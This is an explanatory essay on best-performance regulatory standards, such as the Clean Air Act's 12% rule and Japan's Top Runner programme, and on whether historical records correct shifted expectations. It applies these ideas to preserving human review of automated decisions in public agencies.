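Whoever sets a fixed standard may choose a poor number or fail to update it. Meadows's second remedy is to set the goal by the best past performance, so the number comes from actual results. The goal rises when a result beats the previous best, and it doesn't fall after a worse one.

Regulators usually oversee many companies, so they find the best performers and require the others to catch up. The US Clean Air Act does this for toxic emissions from factories, and Japan's Top Runner programme does it for the energy efficiency of appliances and vehicles.

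### The best 12% of factories

Congress adopted this method in 1990, after an absolute standard had achieved little. The 1970 version of the Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air pollutants to levels that protected health with an ample margin of safety. According to *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, the EPA regulated only a few of them in 20 years. Regulators can find out what the cleanest factories emit more easily than they can prove what level of a pollutant such as benzene is safe.

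The current rule is in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. EPA sorts factories into categories, such as pulp mills. If a category has at least 30 existing factories, EPA averages the emission levels of the best-performing 12% of those it has data on. The limit for all existing factories in the category must be at least as strict as this average, so even some of the best 12% may have to improve. EPA can set a stricter limit if it considers one achievable, taking cost into account. In categories with fewer than 30 factories, it averages the best five. A new factory must match the best-controlled similar one.

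EPA has to review each limit at least every eight years. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA doesn't have to recalculate the 12% average in these reviews. The limits therefore don't automatically tighten or loosen when the best factories' emissions change.

It is hard to tell how much the 12% rule has achieved. In 1998 EPA used it to set air limits for pulp and paper mills as part of the "Cluster Rule", which also covered water pollution. Of 565 mills, 155 had to comply with the new air standards, according to *Ex Ante and Ex Post Cost Estimates of the Cluster Rule*. Gray and Shadbegian (2015), in *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*, found that mills cut their chloroform releases by 99%, but much of the fall came before the Cluster Rule took effect. Some mills may have been preparing for it, while others may have been responding to earlier alarm about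 dioxin from chlorine bleaching.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan had efficiency standards from 1980, but officials mostly negotiated them with industry and seldom revised them, as Arakawa and Akimoto (2015), in *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*, explain. Top Runner replaced them in 1999. The government's own guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), argues that starting from the best product on sale gives officials a clear number and shortens the discussions. Siderius and Nakagami (2012), in *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*, describe the procedure:

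1. Officials survey the products on sale and sort them into categories, such as televisions of a certain size.
2. They find the most efficient product in each category. They leave out custom-made products, those that depend on a unique patented technology, and those that cost more than their buyers would save on energy.
3. They set the target at that product's efficiency, or higher if they expect the technology to improve.
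4. Manufacturers get several years to reach the target. The average efficiency of everything a manufacturer sells in the category, weighted by sales, has to meet it.
5. As the deadline approaches, officials survey the market again.

Japan's Top Runner programme covers 32 products, according to Kim's *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (2025). The government can fine a manufacturer that misses a target, but Siderius and Nakagami write that the government relies on public embarrassment. They think this works well with Japanese companies but may not work with foreign ones.

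Kim compares the improvements that officials expected with those that manufacturers achieved:

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Television sets | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Passenger vehicles | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

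The air conditioners in the table did not exceed expectations, although Kim writes that every category did. Siderius and Nakagami point out that products may also beat a target by a wide margin because the target was too easy. By 2002, for instance, every desktop computer on the market met the standard for 2005.

### How much of the improvement came from the rule

To measure the rule's effect, evaluators have to estimate how much products would have improved without it. Arakawa and Akimoto did this for air conditioners. In the decade before Top Runner, the electricity use of new models fell by 0.9% a year. From 1999 to 2004, while manufacturers were working towards the first target, it fell by 3.4% a year, and then by 0.2% in the gap before the second. From 2006 to 2010, with a new target in force, it fell by 2.6% a year, and over the next three years by 0.1%.

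This stop-start pattern is good evidence that the targets mattered. If progress without the rule would have continued at the old rate of 0.9% a year, the rule accounts for about three quarters of the progress in the first phase and two thirds in the second. These shares are probably too high, because manufacturers may have brought forward improvements they would otherwise have made in the slower years. Progress averaged roughly 2.2% a year over the whole period from 1999 to 2013, which reduces the rule's share to about three fifths.

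Arakawa and Akimoto criticise an earlier evaluation by Kazunari Kainou for crediting the rule with all of the improvement. This may be less of a mistake for cars, because new Japanese cars became less fuel-efficient in the 1990s, when they had no fuel-economy standard, despite a high petrol tax (Kainou, in *Why Do Top Runner Energy Efficiency Standard Regulations Result in Large Positive*).

Raising the goal also gets more expensive. Arakawa and Akimoto found that the first air-conditioner standard had no significant effect on prices, but the second raised them by about 19%. They estimate that the two standards together save more money than they cost, but that the second alone costs 26,800 yen per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. By 2006 engineers had already made most of the improvements available in compressors and fan motors.

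That may help explain why the government then went 15 years without revising the target for household air conditioners (The Nation Thailand, *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners*, 2021). A best-performance standard rises only when somebody recalculates it. The next standard is up to 34.7% stricter and takes effect in fiscal 2027 (METI, *New Energy Efficiency Standards Formulated for Home-use Air Conditioners*, 2022). Shoppers have rushed to buy before it raises prices, and shipments in the first half of 2026 were 19.4% higher than a year earlier, according to *Japanese Consumers Rush to Buy Air Conditioners Before New Standards Introduced*.

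Inoue and Matsumoto (2019), in *An examination of losses in energy savings after the Japanese Top Runner*, found that more efficient appliances did not reduce households' electricity use, because households bought more air conditioners and bigger refrigerators. A standard for human control could have the same weakness. An agency might reconsider each disputed decision faster while giving software many decisions that its staff used to make, which could leave people with less influence overall.

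### Fifty agencies

This example uses invented numbers to apply the 12% rule to human control. Fifty public agencies use software to make decisions, and each reports the average number of days people wait for a human to reconsider a decision. The average for all fifty is 20 days. Twelve percent of fifty is six, and the six fastest agencies average 5 days, so the standard is 5 days.

This standard is achievable, because some agencies already meet it. It is also well above current practice, like the goal above full customer satisfaction that raised the standard in the bank simulations. But an agency that takes 40 days may give up on reaching 5 days, as many students with stretch targets did, so it would need several years and intermediate steps.

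Now suppose that budgets shrink and waits at every agency grow by 50%. The average wait rises to 30 days, and the average for the best six agencies rises to 7.5 days, which becomes the new standard if the regulator recalculates it. Because every wait has grown by the same proportion, the same agencies pass as before. The yearly compliance report shows no change, although people are waiting 50% longer.

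A best-performance standard is therefore also a floating goal when the whole field declines together. It stays fixed when only the weaker agencies get worse, but it falls under a pressure that affects every agency at once, as cheap AI does.

The regulator can stop the slide with a rule that the standard may tighten but never loosen. The standard is then the shorter of the old figure and the new average of the best six, so it stays at 5 days after the slowdown.

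A lock can also fix a standard at a level reached by luck. Suppose all fifty agencies are equally good, and their waits vary randomly around 20 days with a standard deviation of 4. In a typical year the six fastest would average about 13.5 days, although no agency could sustain that. A lock would then hold every agency to the luckiest year on record. Ranking agencies by their average over several years would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

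A standard locked to the best recorded performance cannot recover what people lost before the reports began. If agencies once reconsidered decisions in 2 days but the first report recorded 5, the standard would start at 5 days. An absolute minimum of human control, such as a maximum wait, can fill this gap if parliament bases it on what people need. For example, parliament could base the maximum wait on how long a family can manage after an agency stops its payments.

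The Clean Air Act kept an absolute standard for a similar purpose, one that doesn't depend on how well other factories are doing. Within eight years of setting the first limits for a category, the EPA must tighten them if they don't protect public health with an ample margin of safety. For substances that may cause cancer, it must set a further standard unless the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is below one in a million.

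An average, like the one in Spain's customer service law, can hide some people's long waits. A maximum wait would also protect those people. Top Runner uses an average too, so a manufacturer may sell inefficient models as long as it sells enough efficient ones. Siderius and Nakagami recommend replacing that average with a minimum efficiency for each product.

### How agencies could respond

If good results lead to a tighter target, agencies have a reason to hide them. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers, for instance, held back output because if they exceeded their quota, planners would raise it the next year.

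The temptation is strongest when an organisation's own results set its target, as they did for those managers. In the fifty-agency example, if one of the best six cut its wait by 2 days, the standard would tighten by only a third of a day. But that agency would also gain little from being faster, so even a small penalty might discourage it. The manufacturer of the most efficient refrigerator does gain, because its rivals have to spend money to catch up. Public agencies rarely compete for customers, so the regulator might have to reward the best ones, perhaps with a larger budget.

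The fastest agencies may have the easiest cases. An office that reconsiders parking permits will usually be quicker than one that reconsiders disability claims, and a standard based on the parking office's speed could push the disability office to skip medical evidence. The regulator could compare only agencies with similar work, but small groups make the standard weaker. If the regulator copied the Clean Air Act and averaged the best five in any group of fewer than 30, a group of five agencies would only have to match its own average.

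Agencies could also move cases into a category with an easier target. Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimate that manufacturers responded by adding an average of 110 kg to 10% of vehicles. The extra weight made those cars burn more fuel, although the rules were meant to reduce fuel use. If "complex" claims had a longer deadline, agencies might classify more claims as complex.

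Shallow review is the most serious problem, because a best-performance standard can spread it. Suppose three of the six fastest agencies take 2 days because their reviewers confirm the software's decisions without reading the files. The other three read every file and take 8 days. If the standard is the average of the six, 5 days, the three careful agencies fail it and have to hurry.

To prevent this, the regulator could count an agency among the best only if it also met the 80% standard for correcting wrong refusals. If the three hasty agencies failed that test and the next three careful ones took 11 days, the standard would be 9.5 days instead of 5. People would wait longer, but they would have a much better chance of getting a wrong refusal corrected.

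## Whether historical records correct shifted expectations

Historical records may show what people lost before regular reporting began. Ecologists who worry about shifting baselines often propose showing the public old maps, logbooks and photographs. If these help people notice the loss of fish and forests, similar records might also help them notice how much say they have lost over decisions.

A record could change what people believe about the past, what they think is acceptable now, or what they do, and it may change one without changing the others. Suppose a woman reads that in 1995 her benefits office telephoned people before refusing their claims. She may believe it and still think a letter is good enough, or she may decide a letter isn't good enough but never complain. Most studies look at only one of these effects, and several of the best known didn't show anyone a record.

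### Beliefs about the past

The best experimental evidence concerns beliefs. The idea for the study came from Princeton, New Jersey, where Grace Liu, then a student, noticed that people who had barely registered warmer winters missed the ice on a lake where residents used to skate. For *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), she and her colleagues showed some people a graph of a fictional town's winter temperatures and others a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. They made the trend equally strong in both.

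People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperatures did. The effect was moderate (Cohen's d = 0.40, from 799 participants), according to NOMIS Foundation's *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the temperature group had seen the temperatures.

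The researchers give a likely reason in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. In a further experiment with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual. They leave it to future work to find out whether such charts lead anyone to act.

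An agency could present waiting times in the same way. Suppose the average wait to speak to a person starts at 2 minutes and grows by a minute a year. A chart showing whether the average wait was within 10 minutes would change from "yes" to "no" after eight years, and people would probably notice. But the change would come after three years with a limit of 5 minutes and after thirteen with a limit of 15, so a government could choose a limit that put the change in its opponents' time in office. Publishing the average wait for each year alongside the chart would make this harder.

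Without records, people may take a new law as proof of recovery, which is called the policy placebo effect. Lovell, Johnson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 40 fishers and divers on Montserrat, Antigua and Barbuda for *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation*. Half thought sea turtles were increasing, and many credited new laws. But the protection on Antigua and Barbuda was only three years old, and green turtles take 35 to 50 years to produce a new generation. A quarter of those interviewed on Antigua and Barbuda also thought parrotfish were recovering, although surveys had found few.

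Some of these people may have been right about turtles. A hunting ban protects adult turtles immediately, so people could see more of them long before a new generation matures. The turtle assessments that the article cites also date from 2004 or earlier, more than a decade before the interviews. Fishers may also have reported a recovery because they hoped it would end the restrictions. Lovell and colleagues did not aim to study this effect, and they don't know whether it makes people complacent or encourages them to ask for more. For human influence, though, this effect is a good reason to record what happens to appeals as well as when parliament created the right to appeal.

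How people get their information also seems to matter. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people in a new district of Harbin, China, and compared their answers about the local environment with measurements. People who relied on television and other media were less accurate. Direct contact with nature mostly didn't improve accuracy, but people who took an interest in local nature and spent longer on each visit were more accurate. An earlier version, *Shifting Baseline Syndrome and beyond* (2024), had the simpler message that personal experience is better than indirect information.

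The final version fits the British finding that recognising birds by sight predicted knowledge of population trends better than age did. It also suggests that a claimant who has dealt with an automated office for years may know little about how it has changed. But the survey found only a correlation, and people interested in birds may be both more accurate and less inclined to rely on television. It therefore doesn't show that a good record would fail to correct expectations if the evening news reported it.

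### What people think acceptable

The closest thing to a direct test of standards is a survey in two British national parks, reported in *The impacts of knowledge of the past on preferences for future landscape change* (Hanley, Ready and colleagues, 2008). In the summer of 2005, some of the 1,006 residents and visitors surveyed first learned about the park's history. Interviewers then asked everyone whether they would like more woodland, less woodland or no change over the next 20 years.

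In the Trossachs, Scotland, a quarter of the sample saw a woodland map from the 1750s, a quarter saw one from the 1890s, a quarter saw both, and a quarter saw neither. The table shows residents' estimated preferences.

| Old map shown | No change | More woodland | Less woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 44% | 35% |
| 1750s | 18% | 58% | 24% |
| 1890s | 10% | 52% | 38% |
| Both | 20% | 58% | 22% |

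The maps made a statistically significant difference overall, and visitors responded in much the same way. The 1890s map halved support for leaving the landscape alone. But people who saw both that map and the older one were almost as attached to the present as people who saw neither, which is odd if learning about the past weakens that attachment. Interviewers also read out a description with each map, and the one for the 1890s quoted a writer who thought plantations were "beautifying the appearance of the countryside", so some people may have responded to the praise.

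In the Lake District, interviewers read out old travel writing instead. Daniel Defoe called the area barren and frightful in 1722, and fifty years later Thomas Pennant found it picturesque. Support for the status quo was lower among people who heard either passage, but the differences were not statistically significant. The historical information did not significantly affect how much people would pay for the change they preferred in either park, though the groups were too small for a good test.

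This experiment shows that historical information can change what people want without necessarily making them want to bring back the past. People who learned that the landscape had once been different became more open to changing it. If human influence works the same way, someone who learns how her benefits office worked in 1995 may become less attached to the present arrangement and ask for better software instead of more clerks. Unlike the maps, people's years of residence and number of visits to the park had no detectable effect on their preferences.

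In *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation*, McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues (2018) asked 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, to choose between future scenarios for their coral reefs, each with a different cost. They calculated that residents who had noticed the reefs getting worse over the previous ten years would pay $256.80 a year for a protected area, compared with $102.50 for other residents.

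Nobody in this study saw a historical record, so the study can't show that seeing one would raise the lower figure to the higher one. People who love the reef may both look at it more closely and be willing to pay more for it. The researchers also counted people as accurate if they reported a decline, without comparing their answers with measurements of the reefs they knew.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. About two thirds of the sample had noticed a decline, so the average across both groups should be about $206, but the study's estimate for the whole sample is $164. The mismatch may be because the figures come from different statistical models. Respondents also didn't have to pay anything.

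### What people do

People who know what they have lost may still oppose the remedy. On the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire, fishing families have handed down stories of great catches for generations. For *Fisher and diver perceptions of coral reef degradation and implications for sustainable management*, Johnson and Jackson (2015) interviewed 177 fishers and 211 professional divers there. Among the fishers, 89% thought they caught less than earlier generations had, and the young were as likely to think so as the old. A fifteen-year-old said that fishers now show the size of a fish by holding their hands apart, but used to hold one hand at shoulder height above the ground.

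Most divers had no such stories, because diving tourism only began in the 1960s and few had parents in the business. About 77% of divers thought the islands had at least as many fish as an average healthy reef. Johnson and Jackson conclude that the divers' baseline had shifted and the fishers' had not. The contrast is partly due to the questions, since only the fishers compared their catch with that of earlier generations. When both groups compared fish numbers with those of ten years before, 89% of fishers and 81% of divers saw a decline.

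Yet the fishers were much less willing to accept restrictions. On average, they supported 47% of 21 possible measures, such as banning certain nets or closing areas to fishing, while divers supported 73%. Only 11% of fishers thought their own fishing would reduce the number of fish the next year. They blamed the climate, the currents and industrial boats offshore. They also had more to lose, because many had no other trade and couldn't afford to wait for the fish to return.

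Admitting responsibility didn't make people restrain themselves either. Nearly all the divers (94%) agreed that diving damages reefs, but only a third would limit the number of divers. People who remember when a person answered the council's telephone may likewise vote against the taxes that would pay for someone to answer it.

An online experiment with small real payments suggests that people respond differently to a loss they inherited and a loss they caused. In *Back to the future* (Cecchini Manara, Ciscato and colleagues, 2025), British participants in groups of three shared a virtual forest of six trees. Each could cut up to two trees, earning 20 pence per tree, and later replant up to two for 20 pence each. Every replanted tree paid each group member 9 or 12 pence, so replanting benefited the group but cost the person replanting more than they got back. Other participants only replanted,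 in a forest that a different group had cut.

On average, people who inherited a forest and people who had cut the trees themselves replanted about equally. But when fewer trees were left, those who inherited the forest replanted more and those who had cut it replanted less. The researchers think that people who exploit a resource get locked into exploiting it. A simpler explanation is that selfish participants cut more and then planted less. The researchers adjusted for how altruistic participants said they were, but that is only a rough check for selfishness.

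All the participants saw how many trees were left, so the experiment doesn't compare people who have a record with people who don't. But it gives some reason to hope that newcomers will repair a loss if they can see it. Adults who chose to hand their decisions to software may not want to reconsider, whereas someone who turns 18 in 2040 will have made no such choice. Her main obstacle would be not knowing that anything was missing, which a record can show her.

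### The American question about having a say

Between 1952 and 2024, the American National Election Studies (ANES) tracked how much influence Americans think they have by asking whether they agree that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". About 31% agreed in 1952, 27% in 1960 and 41% in 1968. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026), which uses the same surveys, reports that Americans' political efficacy, their belief that they can influence politics, has declined over decades.

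The rise in the 1960s shows why such a series can't replace a record of what happened. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 secured the vote for millions of Black Americans in the South, so formal influence spread while more people felt they had no say. The series could also stay flat if expectations fell as fast as influence, as could answers to other questions about whether people have enough influence.

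Comparisons over time are also less exact than the long record makes them appear. ANES (2026) warns in its codebook that a question's position can change from one survey to the next, with unknown and possibly large effects even if the wording stays the same. The wording has sometimes changed too. *Public Offices Don’t Care* lists small changes in phrasing and a new middle answer from 1988 for a companion question about whether officials care what people think. If 45% of people would have agreed, but a fifth of them choose the middle answer instead, agreement drops to 36% without anyone changing their mind.

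Some survey series have ended. From 1964 until 2004, ANES asked how much the government listens to the people, but it has no figures for the next twenty years, when smartphones and then chatbots arrived.

### What a record of human influence could contain

The election surveys cover only people's feelings about government. A fuller record for a benefits agency, a court or an insurer might contain the following.

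| Entry | How to keep it honest |
|---|---|
| Share of decisions a person made, reviewed or never saw | Describe what the person did and how long it took |
| Share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected | Have outsiders audit a random sample of cases |
| Time to reach someone who can change the decision | Publish the longest waits as well as the average |
| Least human involvement the public finds acceptable | Ask the same question every year, holding accuracy equal |
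| Number of staff who can decide cases without the software | Test them on real cases |
| Date, author and stated reason of each change | Publish the contract or rule that made it |

Some of these records will soon exist. Spain's customer service law, for example, requires companies to publish audited waiting times every year. The last entry in the table is less common, but the example of the Caribbean fishers suggests it is important, because people who blame a loss on the currents have no reason to change the rules.

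A record that starts too late can make shifted expectations worse. Officials have counted salmon systematically in the Columbia River since 1938, the year they completed the Bonneville Dam. People had already been overfishing the river and building dams before then. The National Wildlife Federation's *The New Normal Is Already a Loss* (2025) uses this case to warn against treating the first count as the natural state. An agency that began its record of human influence in 2026 would make the same mistake, because it had already moved many of its decisions to software.

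Researchers can sometimes fill in the earlier years from documents written for other purposes. Lovell and colleagues found old maps of the Caribbean with notes such as "sharks without number". An agency's equivalent might be a 1985 training manual with instructions on how long clerks should spend on an interview, or a telephone directory with a number for every local office. These sources show what an office promised, which may be more than it delivered, so a sample of old case files would be better where one survives.

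An agency should keep a random sample of complete files, with names removed, as well as the yearly totals, so that future researchers can answer questions nobody has thought of yet. When it has to change a definition, it should use both the old and new ones for a year, so that people can tell how much of the next jump comes from the new definition.

Officials need historical records as much as the public does. *Reversing personal and institutional shifting baseline syndromes* argues that British institutions, as well as individuals, have come to accept degraded nature as normal, and that this is holding back recovery in the national parks. Telling visitors about the past would not be enough if officials kept setting targets against a recent baseline. Parliament could require an agency proposing a new target to compare each year's figures with the earliest reliable ones.

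### Nostalgia, disbelief and despair

Historical records can also show that an accepted baseline is wrong. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a CORDIS report on an EU research project, describes how fur-trade records and whaling logbooks showed that beavers in Canada and humpback whales in the Atlantic probably once had larger ranges than modern data suggest. By contrast, conservationists had considered the white-clawed crayfish native to Spain and endangered, but sixteenth-century documents showed that people had introduced it fairly recently.

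A record of human decisions could also surprise people. Suppose they remember that a clerk used to interview every claimant. The files might confirm this, but also show that claimants waited nine weeks for the interview and that one clerk refused nearly every claim they handled. A record that left out the delays and errors would make the old system look better than it was, and even a complete set of files would omit the people who never dared to apply.

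Experiments suggest that people reject records that embarrass their side less often than many fear. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) gave Americans a passage in which Donald Trump suggested that crime was rising, and gave some of them official statistics showing a long decline. Those who saw the statistics, including Trump's supporters, became more accurate about crime, but their opinion of him didn't change. So a historical record can correct a politically sensitive belief without changing the attitude that people might expect to depend on it.

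A historical record can also cause despair among people who believe it. *A Nation Veering off Course* proposes that Americans who constantly hear stories of national decline may come to feel that they have no control over events, and so withdraw from civic life. This theory is about the general political mood, and nobody seems to have tested it with a record of human influence. But a chart showing that the public's say has fallen every year for thirty years could plausibly persuade readers that it will keep falling whatever they do. Including the years in which a court or a protest reversed the trend would make the record more accurate and less discouraging.

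Even a record that people believe and care about may not affect them for long. Hanley and colleagues measured preferences in the same interview in which people saw the maps, and Liu's participants gave their ratings during the experiment, so neither study shows whether the effect lasted. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) followed Americans through several rounds of a study. Articles about climate science made people's beliefs more accurate at first, but the gains soon faded, and sceptical opinion pieces also reduced them. A museum exhibition about the old benefits office would probably do little to correct expectations, but a historical figure has a better chance if people see it when they need it, such as on the letter that refuses their claim.

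An agency could measure all three effects in one experiment. It could print the success rate of appeals by wrongly refused claimants, for each of the last twenty years, on a random half of its refusal letters. A week later and again after six months, it could ask recipients in both groups what they believed about the past and how much human involvement they considered acceptable. It would also count how many wrongly refused claimants in each group appealed. If 20% normally appeal and the printed figures raised this to 25%, the agency would need about 1,100 wrongly refused claimants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
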